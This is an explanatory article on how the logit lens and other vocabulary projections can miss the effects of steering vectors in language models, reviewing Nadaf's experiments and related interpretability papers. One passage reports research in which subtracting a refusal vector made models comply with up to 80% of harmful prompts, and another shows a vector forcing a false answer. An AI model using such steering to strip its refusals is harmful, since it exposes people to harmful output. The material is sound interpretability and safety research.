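# What the logit lens and other vocabulary projections miss when a language model is steered

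## What are steering and the logit lens?

Steering means adding a vector, which is a long list of numbers, to a language model's internal calculations while it runs, in order to change what the model does. Researchers have used it to make models refuse requests, answer more truthfully or perform a task not mentioned in the prompt, without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model. The logit lens is a way of inspecting the model's internal calculations by converting the numbers at some point inside the model into a ranking of words.

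The logit lens can be used to check the effect of steering. When a vector pushes a model towards some answer, the push sometimes shows up through the lens in later layers, as expected, but sometimes almost none of it does. Looking at what each technique does to a single prompt helps explain how this can happen.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Both techniques apply to transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the five words would typically be one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. Llama 3.1 8B, one of six models steered in Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers.

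Each token position keeps its own running vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of the $j$-th attention head in the layer, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention heads carry information between positions. In the example, the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is". That vector starts out containing nothing about France or capitals, so all of that information has to arrive through attention.

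After the last layer, three steps turn the vector at "is" into a prediction:

1. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. As Miyashita (2026) notes in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, this discards the vector's length, so that only its direction affects the choice of word.
2. The unembedding, a large matrix usually written $W_U$, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The matrix has one row per token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, that means 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers each. To get the logit for "Paris", the model multiplies the "Paris" row with the normalised vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The logit is high when the vector points in roughly the same direction as the row.
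3. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

### The logit lens

The model itself applies the unembedding only once, at the end. But the residual stream has the same width at every layer, so nothing stops a researcher from applying it earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and named the result the logit lens:

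$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens treats the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as if it were the last layer's output and shows which tokens rank highest. It needs no training, because both the normalisation and the unembedding come from the model. Vocabulary projection is the wider practice of applying these two steps to any internal vector, and the logit lens is one case of it.

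In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found a fairly regular progression across layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and later still the guesses came close to the model's final prediction, often well before the last layer. In a test on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an intermediate layer's top guess after "model with 175" was "million", while the model's final prediction was a comma and the true next word was "billion". A good lens reading therefore tracks what the model is about to output, which may well be wrong.

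The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the lens would return nonsense because the vectors would no longer line up with the rows of the unembedding. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real transformers mostly avoid this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Training also usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Both are tendencies, and a model can depart from them where that helps.

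The post also gives an early example of the lens missing something. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that explains one meaning of "plasma" and then begins the next sentence with the same words, making "plasma" the obvious continuation. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but at that position the lens ranked "plasma" low until the very last layers, even though the word had appeared a few tokens earlier. nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

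Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) after finding that the plain logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer before the unembedding, to undo any rotation, shift or stretching between that layer and the last.

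Researchers also read activations, the numbers inside a running model, with probes. A linear probe predicts a label, such as the correct answer, from a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that does the same. It can find patterns that no weighted sum captures, but it can also score well by guessing, so researchers need to check it with control tasks. As course notes from the Bau Lab point out, somebody has to choose the labels for either kind of probe beforehand, whereas the lens's output is always in the model's own vocabulary.

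### Steering and where the vector comes from

Steering replaces the residual stream at some chosen layer with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a number that sets its strength. The run then continues as usual, except that all later layers now calculate from the altered vector. Nadaf adds $v$ at the last token of the prompt, tries strengths from 0.5 to 5, and reports the best combination of layer and strength.

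The most common recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. One collects two sets of prompts, records the residual stream at the same layer and position for each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_\ell \text{ over set A}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \text{ over set B})$$

What the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving all their differences, including unintended ones. The choice of sets therefore matters more than the arithmetic. Two choices produce vectors with quite different effects.

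The first relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model shown "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", "The capital of Italy is Rome" and a few more such lines will usually complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Without the examples it may not, because the prompt could just as well continue with "a beautiful city". On prompts asking for capitals, Nadaf measured an accuracy of 0.08 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B without examples and 0.84 with five. The information was evidently already in the model, and the examples specified the task.

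A function vector is meant to reproduce the effect of the examples without including them in the prompt. In Nadaf's version, set A has 15 prompts, each with five worked examples followed by a new question, and set B has the same 15 questions with no examples. Both sets ask about the same countries, so the countries cancel out. The 15 questions have different answers, so no single capital can dominate the average. The result is roughly the effect of having seen the examples, plus traces of incidental differences such as the longer prompt.

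Todd and colleagues, who introduced the term, built their vectors in a more selective way. They began with the simple approach of averaging the residual stream over prompts that demonstrate a task and adding the average to a bare prompt. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this worked to a degree: adding the average at layer 12 produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. To improve on it, they looked for the attention heads responsible:

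1. They gave the model prompts with scrambled examples, in which each word stood next to a random answer, so that the task was hard to infer.
2. They replaced the output of one attention head with that head's average output on properly matched examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head, kept the ten with the largest effect across tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

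The sum is the function vector. Over six tasks, adding it to bare prompts raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the plain average raised it only to 9.5%. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with Amsterdam when the country-capital vector was added. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has, rather than carrying out the task itself.

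One construction is a difference between whole residual streams and the other is a sum over a few attention heads, so results for one may not hold for the other. In both cases, the same vector should produce "Paris" after a prompt about France and "Tokyo" after a prompt about Japan.

An answer vector, by contrast, should produce "Paris" after both. Its two sets of prompts differ in which token is correct. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) picked one target answer, averaged the residual stream over prompts for which it was right, and subtracted the average over prompts for which something else was right. In a set of geography questions, the target "Spanish" was right for 56 prompts and wrong for 508. Billa then applied the resulting vector to the 508 prompts and measured how far the probability of "Spanish" rose. For a prompt like "In Germany, people speak", a successful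 vector therefore makes a wrong answer more likely. In a demonstration on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, a vector of this type changed the completion of "The capital of England is" to "Paris".

A function vector succeeds when the model answers each question correctly, while an answer vector succeeds when one particular token becomes more likely, even where that token is wrong. Much of the literature calls both "steering vectors", which makes it easy to apply a finding about one to the other.

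### Three ways to point the lens at a steered model

With a steering vector in hand, there are three different things one can put through the lens.

| Reading | What goes into the lens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered reading | $h_\ell$ from a normal run | Does the model already rank the answer highly at this layer, with no vector added? |
| Vector reading | $v$ alone | Which tokens does the steering vector itself point towards? |
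| Steered reading | the residual stream, at layer $\ell$ or later, from the run with $v$ added | Which tokens rank highly at this layer once the vector is in place? |

Suppose someone adds a country-capital function vector at layer 4 while the model processes "The capital of France is", and then looks at layer 20. The unsteered reading shows whether "Paris" would have ranked near the top at layer 20 without the vector. The vector reading shows whether the vector itself decodes into something recognisable, such as the names of cities. The steered reading shows whether "Paris" ranks near the top at layer 20 with the vector added. Any combination of results is possible. For example, "Paris" could rank near the top only in the steered reading, even though the vector decodes into nothing recognisable.

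Only the steered reading shows what the intervention changed. The unsteered reading comes from a run without the vector, so it describes the model's starting point, though it may still help predict whether steering will work. The vector reading involves no prompt and no later layers. It also does not reflect steering strength. Because the normalisation discards length, $v$ gives the same ranking of tokens at a strength of 0.5 as at a strength of 5, although the two may affect the model very differently.

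At the layer where the steering vector is added, the steered reading is a weighted mixture of the unsteered reading and the vector's own reading, so it can be worked out from those two. From the next layer onwards, the attention heads and MLPs have reacted to the vector, and the only way to find out what they added is to run the model. A steered reading also needs to be compared with the unsteered reading for the same prompt and layer, because "Paris" near the top is evidence of steering only if it wasn't there without the vector.

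Nadaf takes all three readings, but the paper's main comparison is between steering success and the unsteered reading. Billa's central measure is also an unsteered reading, and the paper uses the vector reading to explain why the unsteered one predicts success. So when either paper reports that the lens found or missed an answer, the first thing to check is whether the vector was added during that run.

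## How can a vector change the answer without pointing at the answer's words?

A steering vector affects the output in two ways. It travels up the residual stream unchanged, and it also changes what later layers add to the stream. The logit lens, applied at the layer where the vector goes in, picks up only the unchanged vector. A vector that doesn't point towards the word "Paris" can therefore still make the model answer "Paris", if a later layer responds to it by adding something that does.

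### The direct and the indirect effect

The residual stream after the last layer, $h_L$, equals the residual stream at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the layers in between contribute:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $k$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h_\ell$ changes the first term by exactly $\alpha v$. It also changes the sum, because each $u_k$ depends on what layer $k$ receives. For a small enough step the change in the sum is proportional to the step, so a matrix $M$ can describe it:

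$$\Delta h_L \approx \alpha v + M\alpha v = (I + M)\,\alpha v$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The final normalisation and the unembedding then turn this into a change in the logits. With $N$ for the derivative of the normalisation, the result is

$$\Delta \text{logits} \approx W_U N (I + M)\,\alpha v = \underbrace{W_U N\,\alpha v}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{W_U N M\,\alpha v}_{\text{indirect effect}}$$

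The direct effect depends on how far $v$ points along each row of the unembedding. A lens at the injection layer shows only this effect, and only approximately, because the lens normalises by the size of the residual stream at that layer, while the model normalises by its size after the last layer. One layer further up, the lens also includes that layer's response to the injected vector, and so on until the last layer.

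The formula also explains how a single function vector can produce "Paris" after France and "Tokyo" after Japan. Neither $v$ nor $W_U$ depends on the prompt, so the direct effect is nearly the same for both questions. It could raise the logits of all capitals together, with the prompt determining which one ranks highest, but it could not favour Paris in one case and Tokyo in the other. $M$ does depend on the prompt, because the layers that react to the vector are also processing France or Japan, so the effect through $M$ can differ between the two. An answer vector for "Spanish" should promote the same word whatever the prompt, so its direct effect might be enough.

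If $J_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$'s contribution with respect to its input, then $I + M$ is the product $(I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})$. Nadaf's best country-capital vector for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B goes in at layer 4, with 28 layers still to come. The product therefore expands into $2^{28}$ terms, or about 268 million. A lens at layer 4 includes only one of them, the unchanged copy, and leaves out the rest. Most of those are probably tiny, so their number doesn't measure how large the indirect effect is.

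*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates a close relative of $I + M$ for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The method takes the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at each earlier layer, then averages it over token positions and a thousand prompts. The result is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which this matrix equals $I$, so $M$ is zero. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, where few layers remain to react, and diverge in earlier layers. Because the Jacobian lens averages what later layers do across many prompts, it can differ from the $M$ of any single run.

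### A model with three numbers

To illustrate the two effects, suppose the residual stream has three numbers, $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and the vocabulary has two tokens. The logit of "Paris" is $x_1$, the logit of "the" is $x_2$, and $x_3$ has zero weight in both. Before steering, the residual stream is $(0, 1, 0)$. Without normalisation, the logits are 0 and 1, and the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 0.27.

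Steering adds $(0, 0, 2)$, which makes the vector $(0, 1, 2)$. Neither logit has changed, so the lens still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.27. A later layer then adds $3 \cdot \max(0, x_3 - 0.5)$ to $x_1$, so it has no effect unless $x_3$ is above 0.5. Here $x_3$ is 2, so the layer adds 4.5. The vector becomes $(4.5, 1, 2)$, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.97. The steering vector has no direct effect on the logits, and the whole change comes from the later layer.

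The example also shows where the first-order formula fails. At the start $x_3$ is 0, which is below the threshold, so a small nudge has no effect and the formula predicts that steering will do nothing. Averaging the derivative over the whole step fixes this. The derivative is 0 while $x_3$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and 3 while it goes from 0.5 to 2, so its average is 2.25. Multiplying that by the step of 2 gives the correct 4.5. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) apply the same idea to real models by raising the steering strength in ten equal steps and averaging the gradients. Ten steps in the toy model would give 4.8, compared with the exact 4.5.

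Real models also normalise the vector, often by dividing it by the square root of the average of its squared entries (root-mean-square normalisation). The table shows the probability of "Paris" with and without this step, and includes a second steering vector that points the opposite way.

| Stage | Vector | "Paris", no normalisation | "Paris", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (0, 1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.15 |
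| Just after adding (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Output after adding (0, 0, 2) | (4.5, 1, 2) | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Just after adding (0, 0, −2) | (0, 1, −2) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Output after adding (0, 0, −2) | (0, 1, −2) | 0.27 | 0.32 |

With normalisation, the lens reading at the injection layer rises from 0.15 to 0.32 even though $x_1$ is still 0. The larger $x_3$ makes the vector longer, so normalisation reduces $x_2$ from 1.73 to 0.77 and the lead of "the" shrinks. In a larger vocabulary, all the unlikely tokens would gain a little probability.

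The reading doesn't show the cause. Adding $(0, 0, -2)$ moves it by exactly the same amount, but the later layer doesn't respond to a negative $x_3$, and "Paris" never becomes the more likely token. So a rise in probability at the injection layer may mean only that the vector was long. Nadaf's measure avoids this problem because it checks whether the right token is among the ten highest, and shrinking all the logits together doesn't change their order.

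### How later layers turn the vector into an answer

In a real model, attention heads and MLPs play the role of the toy model's later layer. An attention head compares the query vector at the current position with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. The head uses the weights to sum the value vectors from these positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. A steering vector can change which positions the head draws on, or the value vectors it reads from them.

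Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied the choice of positions by adding a vector $r$ to the queries only. This raises the score of position $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \lambda\, \frac{r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

where $k_j$ is the key, $d'$ its length in numbers, and $\lambda$ the steering strength. If every score rises by the same amount, the softmax cancels it out. The vector matters only where keys differ. Suppose a head at "is" gives equal scores to "The" and "France", so that each has a weight of 0.5. Raising the score of "France" by 2 lifts its weight to 0.88, and the head now brings in much more information about France. The vector itself needs to contain none of it.

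Luo and colleagues tested how much depends on this by removing the directions in which keys vary most from the vectors they add to queries. Removing directions that account for as little as 20% of that variation largely eliminated the steering effect on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Shifting attention can evidently steer a model by itself. But a vector added only to the queries can act only by shifting attention. A vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP inputs all at once, as Luo and colleagues point out, so their result does not show which of these matters most in residual-stream steering.

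Cheng and colleagues separated the effects of attention weights and values on refusal. They steered three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, with the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. For every generated token, they ran the model once without steering, stored its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. In another version, they replaced the values in the same way.

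Steering made Gemma comply with 80% of the harmful prompts in the test set. Compliance was still 74% when the attention weights were frozen, but fell to 6% when the values were frozen. Across all three models and both kinds of steering, freezing the weights removed 8.83% of the effect on average, while freezing the values removed 64%. Refusal steering seems to depend much more on the values that attention heads read than on which positions they read from.

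The value route also lets us inspect one piece of $M$ directly. Apart from a scaling factor, each head transforms a steering vector by multiplying it with fixed matrices, so we can compute the result without a prompt and project it onto the vocabulary. A refusal vector that Cheng and colleagues trained for Gemma projects to tokens such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After one head in layer 16 transforms it, it projects to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". They chose these words from the top 20 for heads they had already identified as important, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. For one head in layer 17, words about harm appear only if we flip the sign of its output.

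These results may not carry over to function vectors, because Cheng and colleagues steered at every position, while Nadaf steered only at the last token of the prompt. In "The capital of France is", a vector added at "is" cannot affect the values at "France", because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector can make a head bring more information about France to "is" only by changing the head's attention weights. Otherwise, an MLP must use the information already there. So attention weights could matter much more for a country-capital vector than they do for refusal.

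An MLP consists of many small units. Each takes a weighted sum of its input, applies a function that is close to zero below some threshold, and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to the result. The later layer in the toy model is one such unit, reading $x_3$ and writing to $x_1$. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the steering vector from the input to every MLP but left it in place elsewhere, steering lost about 45% of its effect. This loss overlaps with the 64% for values, because changing an MLP's output also changes the values that later heads collect.

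In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the penultimate layer worked mainly through the MLP that follows it, while one at the last layer acted directly on the unembedding. They also tracked how the shift caused by a vector at an earlier layer changes in later layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. One layer after the injection, the shift was nearly uniform across tokens, with a similarity of at least 0.8 to its average. It then changed direction in later layers and soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers.

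By the end of the network, the shifts from different injection layers had become similar again, except for the shift from the last layer. Sinii and colleagues found similarities of at least 0.75 between the other layers' average shifts when they reached the unembedding, but only around 0.21 between any of these and the last layer's shift. This suggests that the layers after the injection point shape much of the final shift, wherever the vector is injected.

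A steering vector can also change the answer through normalisation. Each attention block and each MLP normalises its input before using it, so adding a long steering vector shrinks everything else in that input. In the toy model, this cut the normalised value of $x_2$ by more than half, although the vector did not change $x_2$ itself. A unit that depended on $x_2$ might then drop below its threshold and stop responding.

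In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found units in the last MLP, which they call entropy neurons, that act through the final normalisation. In GPT-2 Small the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 independent directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost only to these directions, which the paper calls an effective null space and which correspond to $x_3$ in the toy model.

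To measure how entropy neurons influence the output, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a unit's activation with its average and recorded how much the model's prediction error changed. They did this once letting the normalisation scale respond and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen units, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They saw the same pattern in several other models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without normalisation. The same units are present in those versions, but they can no longer affect the logits by changing the normalisation scale.

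Entropy neurons show that a component can affect a model's output even when its vocabulary projection looks empty. They are weaker evidence about steering towards a particular answer, because rescaling all the logits together changes the model's confidence but almost never its top choice. A vector that replaces "a" with "Paris" must also act in some other way.

A steering vector can also be hard to read without lying in this null space. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of less than 0.02 with any given row of the unembedding. Almost any vector that wasn't built from the answer's row will therefore point in a very different direction from that row, and its highest-ranked tokens may be largely accidental.

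### Reading directions and steering directions

Even at the last layer, where nothing is left to react, the best direction for steering a concept can differ from the direction for reading it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave this difference a precise form. They write the probability of the next token $y$ in a context $x$ as

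$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the vector that the model produces for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's row in the unembedding.

A concept such as "French instead of English" has two representations. One is the difference between unembedding rows that is shared by pairs like "king" and "roi", or "queen" and "reine". The other is the direction among context vectors that makes French more likely without changing independent concepts, such as male or female. Park and colleagues prove that the first corresponds to reading a concept with a linear probe and the second to steering it.

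Suppose, in two dimensions, that the rows for French and English words differ by $(1, 0)$, and the rows for female and male words by $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the context vector raises the log-odds of French over English by 1, but also those of female over male, because $(1,0)\cdot(1,1) = 1$. Adding $(1, -1)$ also raises the log-odds of French by 1, but leaves the log-odds of female over male unchanged. The clean steering direction for French, $(1, -1)$, is therefore 45 degrees from the reading direction, $(1, 0)$.

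The two are related by what Park and colleagues call a causal inner product, an alternative to the ordinary dot product under which independent concepts are perpendicular. In the example it is

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top C\, b, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under this product, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are perpendicular. Multiplying a reading direction by $C$ also gives the matching steering direction. $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, -1)$, and $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, which changes gender but not language. For a real model, Park and colleagues propose the inverse of the covariance of the unembedding rows as $C$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes an equivalent approach, transforming both spaces so that the ordinary dot product works and each concept has a single direction.

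The theory shows that a vector can steer a concept without pointing the same way as the concept's words, but it doesn't by itself explain how a vector can steer without a lens registering it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) specifies that the context vector is the output of the last layer, so there is no $M$. The direction $(1, -1)$ still raises the logits of French words relative to English ones, and a lens at that point would register it.

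Applying the idea at an earlier layer requires replacing the rows of $W_U$ with the rows of $W_U N (I + M)$, which describe how a vector added at that layer effectively changes each token's logit. In the toy model without normalisation, the "Paris" row of $W_U$ is $(1, 0, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the steering vector $(0, 0, 2)$. With $M$ averaged over the steering step, the effective row is $(1, 0, 2.25)$, which is strongly aligned with the steering vector and has a dot product of 4.5 with it.

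*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* critically re-examines the geometry that Park and colleagues measured in real models, and reports that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so finding that two concepts have perpendicular directions is weak evidence that the inner product captures their meaning. The difference between reading and steering directions does not depend on those measurements, because it follows from the softmax formula.

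### What the lens must show at the last layer

After the last layer, $M$ is zero because no layers remain, and the lens does exactly what the model itself does next:

$$\text{softmax}\big(\text{lens}(h_L)\big) = \text{the model's next-token distribution}$$

If steering changes the next token, a vocabulary projection of the steered run at the last layer must show the full change. The effect can stay hidden only between the layer where the vector is added and the layer that converts it into something the unembedding reads. The number of layers between them depends on the model and the task. If the conversion happened in layer 31 of 32, a vector added at layer 4 could go undetected through most of the network.

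Nadaf suggests three ways vectors could steer Llama and Gemma while leaving little trace in the logit lens: they could change attention, change which MLP units respond, or act through a subspace perpendicular to the unembedding. Any of these could carry the effect part of the way through the model. But a vector that stayed in the perpendicular subspace through the final layer could only rescale the logits, so its influence must leave that subspace to produce a different word.

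We can also use the identity to check published numbers. For country capitals on base Llama, Nadaf reports a steering accuracy of 0.880. But the right token was among the top ten in the steered readings for at most 7.8% of questions, even in the best result across all layers and prompt templates. If those layers include the last one, the two figures cannot describe the same token in the same run, because when "Paris" is the model's most likely next token, it is also at the top of the final reading.

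Differences in scoring may be part of the explanation. Nadaf counts steering as successful if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens score uses only the first. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would therefore count as a steering success but fail on the lens score.

The identity holds for each position separately, so a vector can leave the next token alone and still change a later one. In one of the Jacobian lens experiments, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They then added a vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message. The model named lightning only when it reached the part of its reply where it reported the thought. A last-layer reading taken before that point could have been accurate about the next token without revealing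 the vector's later effect.

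## What happened when steering success was compared with the logit lens?

Nadaf hypothesized that function vectors sometimes fail because the model lacks the information the task needs. In that case, the logit lens shouldn't reveal the correct answer either. If the answer was visible through the lens and steering still failed, the problem would lie with the steering. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced correct answers that weren't visible through the lens at any layer, and this mismatch was more common than the reverse.

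But the lens readings came from the model without the vector. In most of the ten cases, the model rarely gave the right answer on its own, so when the lens didn't show the answer, it was probably accurate about that run.

### How the experiment worked

Each of the twelve tasks has 60 to 95 questions with short answers. Six tasks are about words and facts: antonyms, synonyms, hypernyms (categories, such as "animal" for "dog"), capitals, Spanish translations and the typical colours of objects. Two are about grammar (past tenses and plurals) and three are about spelling (putting a word in upper case, giving its first letter and reversing it). The last task is to rewrite a phrase with the opposite sentiment.

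Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each task. Some are ordinary sentences, like "The capital of France is", and others look more like code, such as "capital(France) =". Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests.

For every task and model, Nadaf computed two scores:

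- **Steering:** Build the function vector from 15 questions, with and without worked examples. Add it to 50 bare test prompts, trying different layers and strengths, and take the highest accuracy.
- **Lens:** Run bare prompts without any vector. At each layer, count how often the first token of the right answer is among the ten highest-ranked tokens, and take the best layer.

A method succeeds on a task if its score is above 0.10. For steering, that means at least 6 correct answers out of 50.

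Steering worked better than Nadaf had predicted before running the models. He expected an accuracy between 0.30 and 0.50 for plurals, but the average over the six models was 0.958. Putting words in upper case was a negative control, which he expected to reach at most 0.05, but it averaged 0.473.

The vectors also worked on prompts with different wording. Nadaf took the vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, which gives 56 pairs per task and 4,032 in total. On base Llama, average accuracy for capitals fell only from 0.665 to 0.632. The largest drop was for Spanish translations, from 0.833 to 0.656. The vectors evidently capture something about the task, not just the phrasing of one prompt.

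Six models of similar size are still a narrow sample. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of those models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Good steering results on Llama, Gemma and Mistral therefore don't guarantee good results on other models.

The website of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, lists Nadaf's paper. It also lists posters from side events, such as Einbinder's *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), so being listed there doesn't mean a paper was part of the main programme.

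### In most cases both methods succeed

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Even without the vector, the lens crossed the threshold in 61 of the 72 cases, including all twelve tasks on base Gemma. The pattern named in the paper's title, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, occurred in about one case in seven.

Of the ten steering-only cases, four are on base Llama, one on instruction-tuned Llama, two on instruction-tuned Gemma and three on instruction-tuned Mistral. The instruction-tuned model had fewer such cases than the base model for Llama but more for Gemma and Mistral, so these counts don't suggest a general trend.

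In the paper's own list of scores, the lens does better than steering in 12 of the 72 cases, although Nadaf writes that steering accuracy exceeds the lens score for every task on every model. Six of the 12 are the upper-case, Spanish and word-reversal tasks on the two Mistral models. For example, on Spanish translation with base Mistral, the lens scored 1.00 and steering scored 0.92.

The other six come from the sentiment task, one for each model. The two scores are hard to compare on this task. The first token of a rewritten phrase could be almost anything, so Nadaf instead checked whether the residual stream leaned towards positive or negative words. With only two possible results, random guessing would be right half the time, so passing a threshold of 0.10 doesn't show that the lens worked. The lens scored 0.417 on base Mistral, which is below chance, but this is counted among the three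 cases in which the lens succeeded and steering failed.

This may also explain why Nadaf counts 10 steering-only cases in the main table but 14 in a follow-up with a tuned lens. The two counts would agree if the follow-up had scored the sentiment task by first tokens and the lens had failed on five of the six models.

The threshold also affects the count in the other direction. On base Gemma, the first-letter task counts as a success for both methods, although the lens scored only 0.105 and steering scored 1.00. Synonyms on the instruction-tuned Mistral count as a failure for the lens, which scored 0.091 (8 of 88 words). One more word would have moved that case into the group of 58 where both methods succeed. The table is a rough summary, and it hides some large score differences within that group.

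### Capitals on base Llama

Nadaf's main example is the capitals task on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The best function vector comes from the template "country_capital: France →". Adding it at layer 4 gives an accuracy of 0.88, slightly better than the 0.84 the model reaches with five worked examples.

The lens score stays below 0.01 from layer 1 to layer 20, then rises slightly to a peak of 0.056 (5 of 90 countries) at layer 32. Nadaf reports an 82-point gap between steering and the lens, and concludes that the vector works through parts of the residual stream that the unembedding cannot decode.

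But layer 32 is the last layer of this model, where the lens shows the model's own next-token prediction. A score of 0.056 there means the unsteered model ranked the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens for only 5 of 90 countries. If the model would have continued "The capital of France is" with "a beautiful city", the lens is working correctly when it shows "a" and not "Paris".

Most of the 82-point gap is the effect of steering. The vector raised accuracy by 80 points, from 0.08 to 0.88. A perfect lens applied to the unsteered run would have produced a gap of about that size, because it would have shown that the model was not going to name the capital.

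The low readings at earlier layers are harder to interpret. The unsteered model might have represented "Paris" at layer 15 without going on to say it, in which case the lens missed it, or it might not have represented "Paris" there at all. The lens score can't distinguish between these cases, so Nadaf later trained nonlinear probes on the same activations.

### The distance between steering and reading

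For each task and model, Nadaf also compared the best layer for adding the vector with the first layer at which the lens score reaches 0.10. For plurals on base Llama, these are layers 8 and 24. For capitals on the instruction-tuned Llama, they are about layers 5 and 30. The median distance between the two layers is 12 layers, and the largest is 26.

These figures leave out every case where the lens never reached 0.10, including capitals on base Llama. The best injection layers also vary more than the main examples suggest. Nadaf emphasises layers 2 to 8, but the average best layer across all tasks is about 11 of 32 for Llama, 13 of 32 for Mistral and 21 of 42 for Gemma.

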